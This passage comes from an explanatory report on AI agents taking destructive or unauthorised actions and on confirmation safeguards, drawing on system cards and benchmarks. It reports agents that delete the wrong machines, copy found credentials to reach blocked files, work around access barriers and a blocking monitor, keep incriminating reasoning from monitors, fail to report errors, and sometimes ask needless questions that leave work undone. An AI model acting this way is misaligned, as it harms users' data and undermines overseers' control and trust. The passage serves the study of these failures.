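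In one real session, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in OpenAI's summary. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it cleaned up machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It shut down programs that were running and removed working copies of code, then acknowledged that some work might be lost. In another session, the agent could not read some cloud files, so it searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine, much as the PocketOS agent had used a token meant for something else.

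OpenAI attributes most of this behaviour to agents being eager to finish the task and reading instructions as allowing anything the user has not clearly prohibited. The problem can be worse when an agent's instructions stress persistence.

If an agent reads its instructions as permitting anything they don't forbid, it has decided how to weigh risk against delay before looking at a single file. When an administrator says only "free up space on the server", this reading allows the agent to delete a 400-gigabyte folder. The opposite reading allows it to delete only what the administrator has named, so in this case it could delete nothing.

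OpenAI also tested whether agents could finish a task without overwriting changes that testers had planted in the files. It reports a score of 0.88 for GPT-5.5 and 0.83 for Sol. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful in this test. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting changes without those instructions, so that the model could work more independently.

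The company's next flagship model did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. Each task had a safe way to finish it. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a written confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to pause for approval, for example before a purchase:

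| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate, although a general rule about purchases can't establish whether the user wants a particular one. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so training can provide much of the same benefit.

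In another test, agents ran into a barrier such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol saw the barrier and looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. The stakes in these tasks were mostly low, and OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards.

In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised about 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. Part of this improvement may reflect gaps in what the monitor could detect, because it relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. The workplace tests counted outcomes, so they should be less affected. In one of them, which covered mistakes like deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, OpenAI reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often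 than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Acting on ambiguous requests

*Task Success Is Not Enough*, the office-task benchmark discussed earlier, shows more clearly what the agents faced. Its tasks combine four kinds of trap (ambiguous requests, look-alike targets, changes that spread to other people, and tempting extra work) with four kinds of situation. A simple program scores the results, so they don't depend on another model to judge them.

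Every model received the full contents of the mailbox, calendar and ticket system. When a user asked it to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, its prompt included both emails that matched. Its instructions were also to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous.

On ambiguous tasks, the models still acted before asking in 10.6% of runs when the possible targets were standalone items, and in 76.1% when the targets belonged to a structure such as an email thread or a recurring meeting. The gap suggests that the models often failed to notice the ambiguity, since the two rates should have been similar if they had noticed it and ignored the instruction to ask. Only eight of the ambiguous tasks involved such structures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

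General ability does not explain why some models make more unauthorised changes than others. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

Some of the labels are debatable. Three people judged a sample of the tasks, and a majority agreed that a question was necessary in 10 of the 13 tasks that the benchmark labels ambiguous.

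### Telling an agent which tools are destructive

An agent might also act too soon because it doesn't know which of its tools do permanent damage. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, studied this with small open models, mainly Qwen3-4B. They built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels:

- It only computes something.
- It reads information.
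- It makes a change that someone can correct later.
- It does something that nobody can take back, such as deleting an event or sending an email.

The instructions required confirmation before any irreversible action, but before training on correct examples, the model took 94 such actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training, it took none without confirmation, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

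The researchers then tested the models in a simulated online shop with tools they had never seen. The untrained model made only 7 unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, while two versions trained on office examples made 37 and 24. Training had made the model more careful with familiar tools and less careful with new ones. It had apparently learned to ask before using tools with certain names rather than before taking irreversible actions.

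At first, the model could not see the labels marking tools as destructive, so the researchers wrote them into the tool descriptions and varied the tool names during training. Showing the model the labels changed its behaviour only a little. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a difference small enough to be chance, although the share of purchases completed after a proper confirmation rose from 32% to 50%.

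The instructions said to ask when information was missing, but no version learned to ask which of two people with the same name the user meant. One trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 meeting-scheduling tasks. These results come from models small enough to run on a laptop, so larger models may make better use of labels.

### Recovering after a mistake

Acting too soon does less damage if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error by itself, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. The tool reports success in that case, so nothing alerts the agent. The researchers restored each situation and let 12 models continue from it, with four levels of help:

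| Help given | Errors corrected, all models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Full recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| The location of the error | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| A repair plan | 11% | 43% | 27% |

To make a full recovery, the model also had to finish the task without damaging anything else and, in tasks with a user, tell the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol, the best-performing model, was tested on only two of the three groups of tasks, so its figures are not strictly comparable with those of the other models.

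Most models did no better when they knew where the error was. A plan helped because it explained what the action had changed and how to undo it. Some of the failure therefore comes from not knowing how to repair the damage, rather than from not knowing the value of what the agent had damaged.

The low rates are partly due to errors that were impossible to fix. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the rest were fixable. In the two groups of tasks that every model attempted, the best model fully recovered from 54% of the fixable errors when it had a plan.

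Researchers examined 30 sessions step by step and found 14 errors that were still fixable at the end. In nine other cases, they could identify exactly when the error became impossible to fix, and it was always when the agent took the mistaken action. Only a check before the action could have helped in those nine cases, because even faster detection would have come too late.

Most models also rarely told the user about the error. In customer-service tasks without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74% of runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. A reversible mistake can become permanent if nobody reports it. For example, an administrator can restore a missing folder from last night's backup only if someone reports the loss before the backup expires.

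### What confirmation costs

Developers now write down when an agent should hold back. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, lists reversibility among the factors to consider when weighing a harm. It says that stopping for human input can waste a lot of time, but that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. OpenAI combines its own confirmation rules for high-risk actions with rules that other developers can adjust.

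*Task Success Is Not Enough* measured what such a rule can cost. On 115 of its harder tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before changing anything the user had not named or sending anything outside the company. The number of tasks changed as follows:

| Model | Fewer tasks with unauthorised changes | Fewer tasks that achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 16 |
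| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 20 | 15 |

For GPT-5.4, the rule is worthwhile if an unauthorised change is at least 1.3 times as bad as an unfinished task. This is again a ratio of the harm from acting to the harm from delay, but a rough estimate of it would usually be enough to decide whether to use the rule. The benchmark also overstates how many tasks the rule leaves unfinished, because it stops when the agent asks the user a question. If the user replied a minute later, the agent could often finish the task.

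Asking the user to approve a list of planned changes might be a less disruptive safeguard. The researchers tried only a weaker version, in which the model had to list its changes before making them. This reduced task completion by less, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of the three models.

Some agents ask when they don't need to. On the benchmark's unambiguous tasks, models asked needless questions and left the task undone in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate and made the fewest unauthorised changes. In the small-model study, the untrained model succeeded in only 32% of tasks where the user asked it to cancel an event and said it didn't need to ask first.

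Asking the user first also takes longer, even when the recovery succeeds. In the SecondChance customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol's successful recoveries took a median of 15 steps when it had a plan that required it to get the user's agreement before repairing an error. They took a median of 11 steps when it had no plan and usually made the repair first.

A person who receives too many requests may stop reading them. At 20 seconds each, reading the 1,904 requests from harmless runs in Waghmare and Sufi's replay would take more than ten hours. A reviewer who read one request in ten and approved the rest would catch about three of the replay's 29 attacks.

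Too many approval prompts can lead people to turn them off, as many users of programming agents already do. Some of the developers who lost files in July may have chosen full-access mode for this reason. Requiring approval for every action may therefore protect users less than requiring it only before permanent deletions, payments and messages.

A confirmation step also has to reach a person. If Railway had replied to the PocketOS agent's request with "Are you sure?", the agent could have answered yes. In OpenAI's automatic review, a second model blocks dangerous commands, so the check doesn't depend on reviewers who get tired. In a test that began just after such a block, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did.

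### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge and bad weighing

An agent that destroys something valuable because it lacked the knowledge to avoid it needs better information. If it had the knowledge but didn't use it, it needs reminders or enforced checks. If it used the knowledge but gave the harm too little weight, it needs different priorities.

Most of the evidence suggests that agents fail to use knowledge they already have. The agent that cleaned up the wrong virtual machines had seen that the names did not match. The models in the email task didn't know which message the user wanted, but their prompt contained everything that made the request ambiguous, so they could have asked. Small models used destructive tools without confirmation even when they could read which tools were destructive. Sol's unintended outcomes fell by more than half when OpenAI added a general rule. The $HOME deletions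 also fit this pattern if one counts knowledge the agent could have gained in a second.

There is also evidence that agents weigh risks badly even when they recognize them. Sol looked for ways around barriers it had seen, and in the deadline-pressure experiments, models used harmful tools that they could correctly identify as forbidden. OpenAI also found that Sol's written reasoning described planned deletions of existing work more explicitly than GPT-5.5's did. In such cases, the agent deletes the work after noticing what it is about to delete.

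When an agent forwards the wrong email, its behaviour alone often can't show whether it missed the second email or saw it and decided that asking wasn't worth the delay. Researchers could test this by keeping the request the same and separately varying the harm a mistake would do and the urgency of the task. An agent that weighs the two should ask more often when mistakes are worse and less often when time is short, while one that hasn't noticed the problem should behave the same way throughout. None of the tests in this section varied both.

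Ignorance of harm and delay was not the main obstacle in most of these failures. The PocketOS agent did not need to know the value of the database or the exact cost of waiting to see that it should look up the volume first. Astra's results also suggest this, since better training reduced mistakes in similar tasks without giving the agent more facts about each task.

However, the design of the tests made this result almost inevitable. Each task either puts the relevant facts within the agent's reach or has a safe way to finish, because it could not be scored fairly otherwise. News reports are also skewed towards cases where the harm was large and a check would obviously have been worthwhile. None of the tests combines a folder whose value nobody on the server can determine with a noon deadline that only an absent administrator knows. In that case, an agent would still have to guess after using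 everything available to it.
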